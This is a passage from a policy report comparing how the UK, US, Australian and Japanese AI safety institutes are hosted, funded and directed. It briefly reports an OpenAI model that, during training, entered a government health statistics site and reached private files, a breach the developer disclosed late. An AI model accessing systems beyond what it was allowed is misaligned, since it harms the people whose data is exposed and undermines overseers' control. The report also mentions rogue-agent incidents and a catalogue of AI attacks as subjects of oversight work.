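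Civil service rules deal with part of this problem. DSIT checks new staff for conflicts of interest, and senior civil servants declare their interests every year. Senior officials may need approval for new jobs for up to two years after they leave, and other officials for up to one year. In 2025–26 DSIT approved all 33 applications it received from departing staff across the ministry and attached conditions to 12. A host outside the civil service would have had to write its own rules of this kind.

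### Pay, money and computing

Civil service pay depends on grade, and AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than most grades allow. DSIT's accounts show that a ministry can pay well above its usual scales. In 2025–26, 13 employees of the department and its agencies earned more than the department's highest-paid director, the government's chief scientific adviser, who received between £205,000 and £210,000. The highest pay was £312,000, about five times the median of £61,431. A year earlier, 23 people earned more than the highest-paid director, and the highest pay was just under £260,000.

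The accounts do not link these salaries to the institute, and DSIT also employed many digital specialists in other units. The figures therefore show how much a ministry can pay scarce experts, but not what the institute's researchers earned. Civil servants also receive a generous pension, to which the employer contributes nearly 29% of pensionable pay.

The institute's budget was large for an AI safety body but a small part of its host's spending. DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026 included £240 million for the institute, about 0.4% of the £58.5 billion total and an average of £60 million a year. A ministry with that much research money can fund an institute of this size without noticeably cutting anything else. NIST cannot, so the host's wealth matters as well as its type.

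DSIT was also responsible for public supercomputing. The Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol started up in July 2025, and the ministry has committed £1 billion to expanding Britain's AI research computing twentyfold. A unit inside the ministry is well placed to ask for time on these machines, but they serve researchers across the country, so their total capacity is a poor guide to how much the institute could use. Announced capacity is also not always available on time. DSIT spent £21.3 million less than planned on AI in 2025–26 because of its supercomputer project.

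Political support was a major reason the institute got its money and exemptions. Rishi Sunak's personal backing explains much of its early growth, as CFG argued, but the institute continued to grow after he left office in July 2024. Under Labour it served two technology secretaries, Peter Kyle and, from September 2025, Liz Kendall. By the end of March 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, signed access agreements with the main developers and released Inspect, a free software platform for evaluations that testers in other countries also use. A senior political sponsor may therefore matter most at the start, before a body has its own budget and reputation. The British case doesn't prove this, because Labour ministers also supported the institute.

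### From safety to security

When the institute was renamed in February 2025, while Kyle was technology secretary, its remit stopped covering bias and freedom of speech. If its testers had found in 2023 that a model gave worse medical advice to patients from one ethnic group, the problem would have been within their remit. After the renaming, they would have had to link it to a serious security risk or leave it to someone else.

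In practice, the government removed some politically contentious topics and kept most of the technical programme, so the research changed less than the new name suggests. In May, techUK (2025), the trade association of the British technology industry, reported that the institute was working on how to keep AI systems under meaningful human control and studying whether AI could disrupt society on a large scale or manipulate people's opinions. The entry for the Head of Alignment dates from April, two months after the renaming. Alignment is a central subject of AI safety and concerns failures that could occur without any criminal or hostile state being involved.

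Kyle could have made a larger change just as easily, since he did not have to amend a law or win over a board. This helps in a field where priorities go out of date quickly, because a minister can move researchers to a new danger within weeks. It is also a risk for staff and outside partners, who cannot know whether a line of research will survive the next minister. Lutnick redirected the US centre just as easily four months later, so the lack of a statute explains the ease of these changes better than the ministry does.

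A new minister can also change a unit's standing without changing its remit. DSIT revised its priorities in December 2025, after Kendall's arrival, and counted the institute's work towards a new aim called "technology you can trust", which put particular emphasis on keeping children healthy online. The aim's only headline indicator was the share of adults who had recently seen potentially harmful content online, which the institute's work would hardly affect. None of the ten principal risks that the ministry was tracking in March 2026 specifically concerned advanced AI. Those were mainly risks to the ministry's own plans, so they don't prove that ministers neglected the subject, but they do suggest that a small unit can sit inside a large ministry without being central to how the ministry judges itself.

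### Australia's branch of the industry department

Australia's institute is a branch of the Technology and Digital Policy Division, one of the policy units in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefs released under freedom of information law, shows how officials designed the institute. The government announced it on 25 November 2025, a week before its National AI Plan, and officials expected the institute to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026.

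The institute monitors and tests advanced AI, shares what it learns with agencies and regulators, and works with experts at home and abroad on safe development. Of its four teams, only the technical evaluation team mainly does hands-on testing. The emerging risks team tracks new dangers and actual harms. The advisory team advises agencies and deals with the intelligence services, and the regulatory engagement team handles requests from the public sector and follows up on whether regulators have acted on known risks. The institute is closer to a policy unit with a testing team than to the British model of a research organisation.

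The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. At a hearing described in Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*, senators heard that only A$3.5 million was for the first financial year. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked why the institute received so little when its UK counterpart had about A$120 million a year, which is about 16 times the Australian institute's four-year average. The Canadian institute's funding is much closer to Australia's, at 50 million dollars over five years.

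Australian officials also planned to hire through ordinary public service procedures. They warned that recruiting staff and buying computer systems would take several months, and that the summer holiday would slow both further. The institute had to follow the government's usual rules on procurement, public spending and security, and the briefs mention no equivalent of the British class approvals. Its first head, Kate Conroy, came from the Royal Australian Air Force, where she led work on AI.

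| | UK institute in DSIT | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the ministry | Directorate | Branch of a policy division |
| Launch | November 2023 | Announced November 2025; testing due by April 2026 |
| Budget | £240 million over four years from 2026–27 | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by March 2026 | Still recruiting in 2026 |
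| Recruitment | Exceptions agreed with the regulator | Ordinary public service procedures |
| Legal powers over companies | None | None |

The comparison is strong evidence that a ministry host does not by itself make a body technically capable. Both institutes belonged to ministries that promote science and industry, and both depended on a minister's support. But the British institute had several times the money, an early push from a prime minister, and permission to depart from the usual hiring rules. It also started two years earlier, so part of the gap in capability may close with time.

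### Borrowed expertise and a changing role

With so little money, the Australian institute relies on other public bodies for part of its technical work. It has its own specialists but also works with CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, according to the institute's *About us* page. This arrangement predates the institute. When members of the Network jointly tested AI agents in 2025, Australia's contribution came from Data61, CSIRO's data science arm, and three organisations outside government: the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and an AI institute at the University of New South Wales. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources coordinated Australia's part in the Network but left much of the technical work to these bodies.

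Borrowing expertise is cheap and fast, and the Signals Directorate has secret knowledge that a new branch of an industry department could not build alone. But the institute does not control its partners' priorities or finances. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists new spending of A$29.8 million for the institute and A$233 million over two years to help CSIRO maintain its research capability, among other things. If CSIRO had to cut its AI research, the institute would lose some capacity even if its own budget stayed the same.

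The institute's role was also unsettled at first. When the government announced it, iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* described it as an industry watchdog that would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. Three months later, officials told the responsible assistant minister that the institute was not a compliance or enforcement body and had no statutory powers. It would not advise the public. The National AI Centre, a separate body that promotes responsible use of AI, would be the main channel for passing the institute's findings to industry and the public.

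The government dropped its plan for an outside advisory body. Startup Daily reported that the body would have provided independent advice from civil society, industry and universities. The department said it would rely instead on existing mechanisms, targeted consultation and the new institute. The institute can offer more technical knowledge than an outside panel that meets occasionally, but its staff work for the department they advise.

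The centre of government then took on a larger role. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was preparing to announce an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate policy across ministries, as Chen reported in *Australia to establish government AI office to coordinate regulation*. A security incident added to the pressure. In June an OpenAI model in training had got into a government health statistics site and reached a section holding private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The prime minister's department, rather than the industry department, led the review that followed.

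On 10 November 2026 the government announced plans for binding rules on frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluations of their models and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could impose penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the institute would supply technical expertise while the regulator enforced the rules. The government had not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover. If the plan goes ahead, the institute will stay in the ministry and keep its advisory role, but companies will know that its findings could help the regulator penalise them.

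### Influence and independence

A common view is that a ministry unit gains influence over policy but loses independence. The British case gives some support for the claim about influence. Oliver Ilott, who led the UK institute, represented Britain at the Network's meeting in Vancouver in 2025. In August he became one of DSIT's interim directors general and joined its senior leadership team. The head of an outside body can also become a senior official, but Ilott did so without leaving his ministry.

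Ministers also used the institute's findings to explain their decisions. In May 2026, when Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on cooperation between their institutes, DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* cited new research by the UK institute on how quickly AI was improving at cyberattacks. This is evidence that the findings reached ministers, but weaker evidence that they influenced policy, because ministers may have wanted the agreement anyway. DSIT's annual report lists tests, publications and staff among the institute's achievements, which measure its activity rather than its effect.

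The worry about independence arises because DSIT was trying to attract AI investment while its institute looked for dangers in AI companies' products. In 2025–26 the ministry announced five zones for AI data centres and set up a unit with up to £500 million to back British AI. A minister negotiating with a company over a data centre might not want the institute to report publicly that the company's newest model is easy to misuse. The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict of interest.

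The institute produced results that were awkward for companies, such as the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed in their system cards. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. But as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) explains, the report combined the results to show general trends, so it was of limited use for comparing developers. Pressure from the ministry is one possible reason. A simpler one is that the institute relied on voluntary access, and any host without legal powers would have had the same motive to avoid embarrassing the companies.

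Results unwelcome to the government are harder to find. The Trends Report described rapidly growing capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, which could have been inconvenient for a ministry that promotes AI, but the government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the findings as a British achievement that had put "hard numbers" into a speculative debate. No published finding from the institute's years in DSIT is known to have directly contradicted government policy, and no minister is known to have suppressed a finding. Both facts are hard to interpret, because the institute tested companies' models rather than the government's plans and may have had few occasions to disagree with a minister. Staff may also have avoided such subjects without being told to.

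The US centre's assessments were reportedly halted even though it sits in a technical agency, which makes it harder to blame the ministry for any such restraint.

Ministry units can also differ in how openly they report their findings. The UK institute published research under its own name throughout its time in DSIT, while the Australian institute is designed to send most findings to ministers, agencies and regulators first. Tim Ayres, the Australian industry minister, told senators he had no doubts about his department's ability to give him "frank and fearless advice". Such advice can be candid because it is private. When the department released its briefs on the institute, it withheld passages under exemptions that include those for Cabinet papers and officials' deliberations, and it could do the same with much of the institute's advice. This confidentiality could become a problem under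 the rules announced in November, because a company facing a large fine will want to see the tests behind it.

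## At the centre of government: the moves of 2026

The centre of government is made up of the offices that directly serve the head of government. In Britain these are the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street (No 10) and the Cabinet Office, which supports the cabinet and coordinates the other departments. In the United States they are the White House and the offices attached to it, such as the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In 2026 both countries brought their AI safety bodies closer to the centre. Britain moved the whole UK institute to the Cabinet Office in July. The Trump administration left the US centre in NIST but asked staff to answer to White House officials. France also runs part of its AI safety work from a security secretariat under its prime minister.

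The usual argument for such a move is that a head of government can act on problems that cross departmental lines. Suppose evaluators find that an unreleased model can break into the software that runs hospitals. A unit in a science ministry has to persuade its own minister, who then has to persuade the ministers for health and policing, while a unit in the prime minister's office can convene all of them the same day. It also has the prime minister's support when the finance ministry divides up the budget.

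A body that works for the head of government will find it harder to publish results that embarrass the government. A new leader often brings in new advisers and rearranges the offices around them. Urgent requests, such as a question the prime minister wants answered before tomorrow's meeting, can also crowd out research that may take months, such as a study of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory.

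### What moved when Britain dissolved DSIT

Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. In a fact sheet of 22 July, the government assigned three of the department's responsibilities to the Cabinet Office: AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector, and the institute. Science and innovation policy went to the business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services, went to an enlarged culture department. According to Verdict, a business technology news site, the business department's brief now includes AI regulation and research funding.

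The institute is therefore no longer in the same department as the main public research budget. As its new employer, the Cabinet Office must take over the hiring exceptions that DSIT had agreed with the Civil Service Commission or apply for its own. The fact sheet also leaves open how close the institute is to the prime minister. Burnham created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines No 10, a new No 10 North for local growth and devolution, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and cabinet. The fact sheet places a new AI Taskforce inside this office but assigns the institute only to the Cabinet Office, which also has other functions, so the institute may be further from the prime minister than the taskforce is.

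After the transfer, the institute still faces the conflict of interest it had in DSIT, because the officials who promote AI in the public sector moved with it. The Cabinet Office also publicises the state's investments in AI companies. In November its *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* announced that two public funds had invested in Agon, a British defence start-up valued at $450 million. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, praised the investment. This deal poses no obvious problem, because the institute mostly tests models from much larger companies, but Narayan speaks for both the institute and the state as an investor in AI.

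### The taskforce, the minister and the adviser

The 2026 AI Taskforce's job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy and find opportunities for growth, prosperity and better public services. It is a different body from the 2023 taskforce that became the institute, and the fact sheet lists no role for it in testing models. Its brief resembles the part of the 2023 taskforce's work that stayed with policy officials when the government founded the institute.

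Verdict reports that Narayan leads the AI work that moved to the centre. The institute's usual route to the prime minister is therefore probably still through another minister, as it was in DSIT, but with fewer departments in between.

Jade Leung gave the institute a more direct route to the centre of government, because until the end of September she was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would step back from both full-time posts because of personal circumstances. She would become the institute's vice-chair, security adviser to the AI Taskforce and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The first two roles keep a personal link between the institute and the taskforce. The government had not yet chosen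 a new adviser to the prime minister.

Leung's earlier roles also make it harder to tell what the transfer changed. Narayan credited her with helping to establish the AI Growth Zones, the data-centre areas that DSIT began announcing in 2025–26. She was therefore probably advising the prime minister while the institute was still in DSIT. If so, the institute's chief technologist had direct access to Downing Street before the move and gave up her full-time role there about two months after it, for reasons unrelated to the reorganisation. In this case, access depended at least as much on her job as on the institute's host.

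### The additional £120 million

John Healey, the chancellor of the exchequer, gave AI a prominent place in his autumn Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported the same sum after Healey presented the Budget four days later.

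The AI Security Institute's new annual budget is unknown because the Treasury's announcement gives no period for the £120 million, although it spreads £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on jobs and growth, "over the next three years". In its research plans, DSIT had allocated the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, so the institute faced a small cut before the move. The four-year total of £240 million dates from the spending review of June 2025 (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*).

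If the institute receives all the new money by March 2030, its four-year total will rise by half, to £360 million. Spread evenly over the last three of those years, the new money would raise its annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. The annual increase would be smaller if the money were spread over a longer period.

The money came three months after the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which fits the idea that being at the centre helps a body win funds, but there were other reasons to spend more on AI security that autumn. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Industry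 had also lobbied for the increase. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the trade association techUK welcomed the funding, which it had requested in its Budget submission.

The rest of the package suggests that the institute owed its extra money more to alarm about AI than to its move. techUK put total spending on AI security at more than £415 million, so the institute received less than 30% of it. Of the rest, £70 million will fund a National Cyber Security Centre unit to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A government spending this much on several bodies at once might well have given the institute more money even if it had stayed in DSIT.

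The package also created new bodies whose work may overlap with the institute's. A £40 million National Agentic Security Unit will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. A £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This differs from testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but both jobs need experts in biology and AI, who are scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute tests both companies' models, so the government will accept a large contribution from developers whose products it examines.

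### What reorganisation costs

In *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019), Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies British government, estimate that setting up a new department costs about £15 million in the first year, with up to £34 million in lost productivity as staff adjust. Moving a unit the size of the AI institute, rather than a whole department, should cost far less, since its researchers can keep their projects and methods. The greater risk is that a few specialists who were hard to hire leave, a loss that would not appear in any budget.

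The government announced the reorganisation while still settling parts of it. On 21 July Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the future home of the Government Digital Service was in question. The government settled this in the fact sheet the next day. Other units had only recently joined DSIT. The Government Cyber Directorate had moved from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, which DSIT justified as putting the cyber resilience of public services alongside digital and AI policy. The UK Space Agency had joined DSIT less than four months before Burnham dissolved the ministry.

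Verdict reported arguments for and against the dissolution. Supporters said a powerful business minister could connect research with industry and win more money for science. Critics feared that Britain would lose its institutional focus on AI safety and that staff would lose momentum while they adapted. Dwayne Stewart, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, thought AI adoption in government could suffer if leadership became fragmented. These predictions date from around the time of the announcement, and most concerned science policy or public services rather than model testing. The institute was better protected than many of DSIT's other units, because the government moved it as a whole, and it received more money in October.

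### A new reporting line in the United States

The American change began with a reported plan to move three senior officials of the US centre, rather than the centre itself, to the White House. The officials, whose names were not disclosed, would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The broadcaster CNA carried the story on 12 October. It was first published by the news site The Information, which cited a White House official.

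The two men already had a role in running the centre. A senior Commerce Department official cited in the same report said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited them to co-manage it six months earlier, or around April. The White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The centre's formal brief from 2025 already included working closely with Kratsios's office, among others, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

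In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the news agency that the centre's officials had recently been "asked to informally report to an office of the White House". AP did not name the office or say how many people were involved, and the White House did not answer its specific questions about the centre. The two reports describe the same direction of change but differ on how far it went. The administration may have carried out its October plan, scaled it back or replaced it with an informal request. Neither report establishes that the three officials changed employer or workplace.

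The centre appears to remain formally part of NIST. AP describes it as a division of the Commerce Department and reports that the head of its parent institute is also its acting director. The centre is still on NIST's website, and no published order is known to have transferred it to the White House.

Even if the host stays the same, a second line of command could disrupt the centre's work. Suppose a senior evaluator wants to spend two months improving a test for biological risks. NIST pays her and provides the laboratory expertise. A White House official then asks her to assess a new Chinese model by Friday instead. If she agrees, the biology work is delayed. If NIST's director objects, no statute establishes which of her two superiors decides.

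This kind of arrangement also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. By then, Lutnick had reportedly shared the centre's management with two White House officials. The administration has not said whether one of them or someone else gave the order to stop.

### The Super Intelligence Force

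The centre's new reporting line was part of a wider change at the White House. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the technology investors who had been the president's main AI advisers, left those posts earlier in 2026. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to CNA, Clayton will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is also on the force.

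The White House told AP that Trump had formally established the force and asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on risks. Neither AP nor CNA reported a formal link between the force and the US centre. The three officials in the October plan would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross rather than Clayton. The centre could give the force technical evidence, since the centre's staff test models and the force's known leaders come from intelligence and defence. But the force could equally rely on the intelligence agencies, which can handle secret material that the centre's mandate does not cover.

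The administration has also left the purpose of government testing unclear. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without explaining how the government would check that they complied. The companies are also hiring outside evaluators, whose access they can limit or end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked AP what role that leaves for government testers. A reporting line to the White House does not itself answer that question, but it might bring an answer sooner, because the same people would negotiate with the companies and direct the tests.

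### The dispute over independence

Critics told AP that the new arrangement could politicise decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful systems. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected more to the appointments of Clayton and Michael. He argued that they present model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, and that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights suffer as a result.

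Nobody has reported officials altering any of the centre's findings. There is better evidence that they kept some from being published, because the centre reportedly stopped publishing assessments in June. The plan to move the three officials became public four months later, so that move cannot explain the halt. But Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about two months before the halt, so White House influence may have contributed through that earlier arrangement. No published evidence shows who made the decision.

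Some of the criticism also assumes that the centre was more independent before. But more than a year earlier, Serena Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, had argued in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* that NIST's place in the Commerce Department had always created tension between the interests of industry and those of academics and civil society. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, officials proposed a working group on society and technology for the new institute, but it became a group on safety and security. So the centre's work had begun to move away from social harms under Biden, while all its staff still answered to NIST.

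Supporters of the White House link argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence has some force. During the disputes over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models earlier in the year, people close to the president reportedly made the decisions and the centre had little influence. Staff who work for Kratsios and Cairncross would at least have a way to put test results before the people who decide. Those people may not use the results, however, and no decision since October is known to have depended on one of the centre's tests.

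The argument about money is weaker, because the administration had asked Congress for a larger budget well before October. The centre's supporters outside the White House include OpenAI, which asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. A developer may sincerely want competent government testers and also prefer voluntary testing to binding rules, so its support does not prove that the centre is independent.

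National security justifies some secrecy, because a published test showing which questions about a pathogen a model answered correctly could help an attacker. But the government could withhold such details and still disclose that it tested a model, the general method and the main conclusion. Toh asked for something close to this when he told AP that decisions with such large public consequences needed a public explanation. The UK institute's 2025 trends report described growing capabilities in biology and cybersecurity without revealing dangerous answers.

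The institute's independence has drawn less attention in Britain than its lack of power. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese advances but described its path as delicate. The institute needs developers to share unreleased models voluntarily, while the government is under pressure to regulate those developers. Now that it is in the Cabinet Office, the institute is closer to any decision to regulate, which could make companies more cautious with it or more eager to stay on good terms.

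### The two moves side by side

The table compares each body before and after its change in 2026. For the United Kingdom, "after" means from 22 July. For the United States, it means from October, when the plan to move the three officials became public, although the White House reportedly helped manage the centre from about April.

| | UK institute, before | UK institute, after | US centre, before | US centre, after |
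|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | DSIT | Cabinet Office | NIST | NIST |
| Reporting line | DSIT officials and ministers | Cabinet Office, with the AI minister in the lead | NIST and the commerce secretary, with two White House co-managers | The same, with some staff reporting informally to the White House |
| Money | £240 million over four years | A further £120 million, period not stated | About $10 million a year | No increase yet |
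| Leadership | Leung as full-time chief technology officer | Leung as vice-chair | Two directors gone within months | NIST's head as acting director |
| Publication | Research under its own name | No known restriction | Assessments reportedly halted in June | No known resumption |
| Mandate | Serious AI risks with security implications | No announced change | Voluntary standards, testing and competition with foreign AI | No announced change |

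The UK institute was the only one to change host and the only one to receive more money. The increase is weak evidence that being at the centre of government brings benefits, because the autumn's security incidents could also explain it. The gap between the two budgets was already large, and we can't tell how much it will widen without knowing the period the £120 million covers.

The halt in publication is the most serious loss on either side, but it does not show that the centre of government is a worse place for such a body. The UK institute is now at the centre, and no one has reported a similar halt there. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to placement. The British government has consistently supported its institute, while the Trump administration quickly removed a director of the US centre.

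Four months of evidence from the UK and two from the US are not enough to judge the effect on research. Work that the UK institute publishes this winter may have begun in DSIT, and staff who dislike the new arrangement may take a year to find other jobs. Independence is even harder to observe, because it matters most when a body finds something its government would rather not hear, and neither body is publicly known to have been in that position since its change.

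The American arrangement would be much easier to undo than the British one. The UK government would have to move its institute's staff, contracts and budget again to send it back to a ministry. Kratsios, Cairncross or their successors could end an informal reporting line with a phone call, and the public might not find out.

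## Inside a public agency, research institute or university: Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Japan, South Korea and Singapore keep their AI safety bodies further from ministers than Britain and the United States do. Japan's is in a public agency for information technology, South Korea's is in a state research institute and Singapore's is in a university, all legally separate from the ministries above them. None of these hosts makes national policy, so each country needs another organisation to turn test results into rules or promises to foreign governments.

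### Who employs, who directs and who speaks for the state

A public agency does work that a ministry has delegated to it. It employs its own staff and signs its own contracts, but the ministry sets its goals and provides much of its money. A public research institute also depends on the state for funds, though most of its employees are scientists and engineers who help decide which projects are worth doing. University academics have more freedom to choose their subjects, and a government that wants particular research from them usually has to fund it through a grant or contract.

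Such hosts can't normally speak for the state. Suppose university researchers find that a popular model explains how to disable a water treatment plant. They can warn the developer and publish a careful paper, but they can't promise a neighbouring country that their government will restrict the model. Only officials can make that promise, and they must first understand the result and agree that it matters. The researchers' distance from government also gives them some protection from ministers, as it does at a British arm's-length body.

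| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Nanyang Technological University |
| Type of host | Public agency | Public research institute | University |
| Political direction | Council of ministries led by the Cabinet Office | Ministry of Science and ICT | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) |
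| Legal basis | Prime minister's instruction, December 2023 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Designation in May 2024 |
| Start | February 2024 | November 2024 | 2022, as the Digital Trust Centre |

### Japan: one agency and twelve ministries

IPA has been an incorporated administrative agency since January 2004, according to Cyber Policy Portal's *Information-Technology Promotion Agency (IPA), Japan*. Much of its work concerns computer security. It collects reports of flaws in software and websites, keeps a database of countermeasures and runs security exercises. The agency has since changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, which keeps the initials.

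Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, ordered the creation of Japan's AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. The Cabinet Office's 2026 draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, describes it as a neutral, specialist public third party that checks the safety of AI. The institute has no power to fine companies or approve products, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

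The institute (J-AISI) has two lines of authority above it. J-AISI (2026) describes a council of 12 ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Office, which reviews government policy on AI safety and receives the institute's plans and results. A steering committee chaired by the institute's executive director assesses individual projects. The secretariat does the daily work inside IPA, which answers to the economy ministry (METI) and the Digital Agency.

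Five research and technology organisations also take part: IPA itself, the basic science institute RIKEN, and the national institutes for informatics (NII), communications technology (NICT) and industrial science (AIST). All have signed partnership agreements with J-AISI that cover joint research, advice and the spread of information.

The council gives many ministries a say. A guideline on AI for helping doctors read scans would concern at least the health ministry, the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute can hear their objections before it publishes, which should make the guideline easier to put into practice, but each ministry can delay it. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization". It says that its members work under different rules for handling information and that its many layers of governance make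 quick, flexible responses difficult. It contrasts this with Britain, where a single ministry made the policy and technical decisions.

The executive director, Akiko Murakami, also divides her time. She came from IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo, and she is still chief data officer of the Sompo group. She knows how a large company uses AI, but she leads a body meant to be a neutral third party while working for a business with an interest in how the state treats AI. The conflict is milder than it would be if she worked for a developer of frontier models.

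The institute's mandate is broad. Its definition of AI safety includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security, so it covers subjects that the UK institute gave up in 2025. It supports the government with research and draft standards, acts as a hub for companies and laboratories, and works with foreign counterparts. It is also meant to help AI spread. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) repeats the government's aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and the Cabinet Office's draft gives the institute nearly the same purpose.

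### Guides, a catalogue of attacks and a contracted tool

Most of what J-AISI has published is advice for companies that build or use AI systems. One guide sets out what to check when evaluating a system, and another explains how to organise a red-teaming exercise. The institute revised both in March 2025. It expanded the evaluation guide to cover systems that handle images and sound as well as text, and it tried the red-teaming method on a prototype and published the detailed procedure. Later publications deal with data quality, responses to AI incidents and the job of a chief AI officer. The chief AI officer guide, from March 2026, covers committees, budgets and reporting lines but not the technical details of models.

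*Known Attacks and Impacts on AI Systems*, a J-AISI document from March 2025, shows the host's expertise most clearly. It summarises attacks described in academic papers, much as IPA collects reports of flaws in ordinary software and lists countermeasures. Red teams can use it as a checklist, and the communications ministry adopted it as reference material for the first meeting of its subcommittee on AI security. Because it reviews published findings, staff could write it without testing a frontier model.

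The institute's evaluation tool required more engineering. Companies following the guides had to turn their general advice into specific test questions and data, which took specialist knowledge and much trial and error. In September 2025 J-AISI released free software that does part of this work. It includes test data, and companies can adapt the code for their own systems. The next month the institute set up a task force of about ten companies to suggest improvements. In a summary of the task force's work, J-AISI (2026) warns of both unsafe AI and "safe but inconvenient AI", which drives users away and costs too much to run. The second concern is natural for a body that sees companies as its main users.

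The tool is weak evidence of expertise at IPA, because outside contractors did much of the work. The Cabinet Office's draft says J-AISI commissioned an automated tool for detecting harmful output, apparently the same one, from the electronics company NEC and others, then published it under its own name. The draft also says researchers at the informatics institute, NII, built a data set for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, which J-AISI then supplied to other countries, again in its own name.

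The Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI lacked the staff and equipment to build evaluation tools or test models itself. Japan's national laboratories knew a good deal about AI safety, but the institute could only use what they had already produced and did not direct their work. It also did not analyze hidden backdoors in models or models designed to steer users' opinions. As a result, the officials wrote, it produced only guides for companies.

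METI, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a funding plan from January, likewise blamed weak staffing and a small budget. Both ministries were arguing for a larger institute, so they had a reason to stress its failings. But METI also supervises the host, so it was criticising an arrangement it was partly responsible for, and the institute's own report confirms the shortage of specialists. J-AISI had said when it opened that it would do no research and development of its own, but two years later the government had decided that this was a mistake.

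### From 30 staff towards 200

J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026. The Cabinet Office counted 31 in April, including people from IPA and RIKEN who also held other posts, so fewer than 31 worked there full-time.

On 19 December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for an immediate increase in the institute's staff to 60. The same day the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told two ministers to aim for 200, about the size of the UK institute, and to bring in people from every ministry, from industry and from universities. Four days later the cabinet adopted Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which promised to double the institute's staff quickly.

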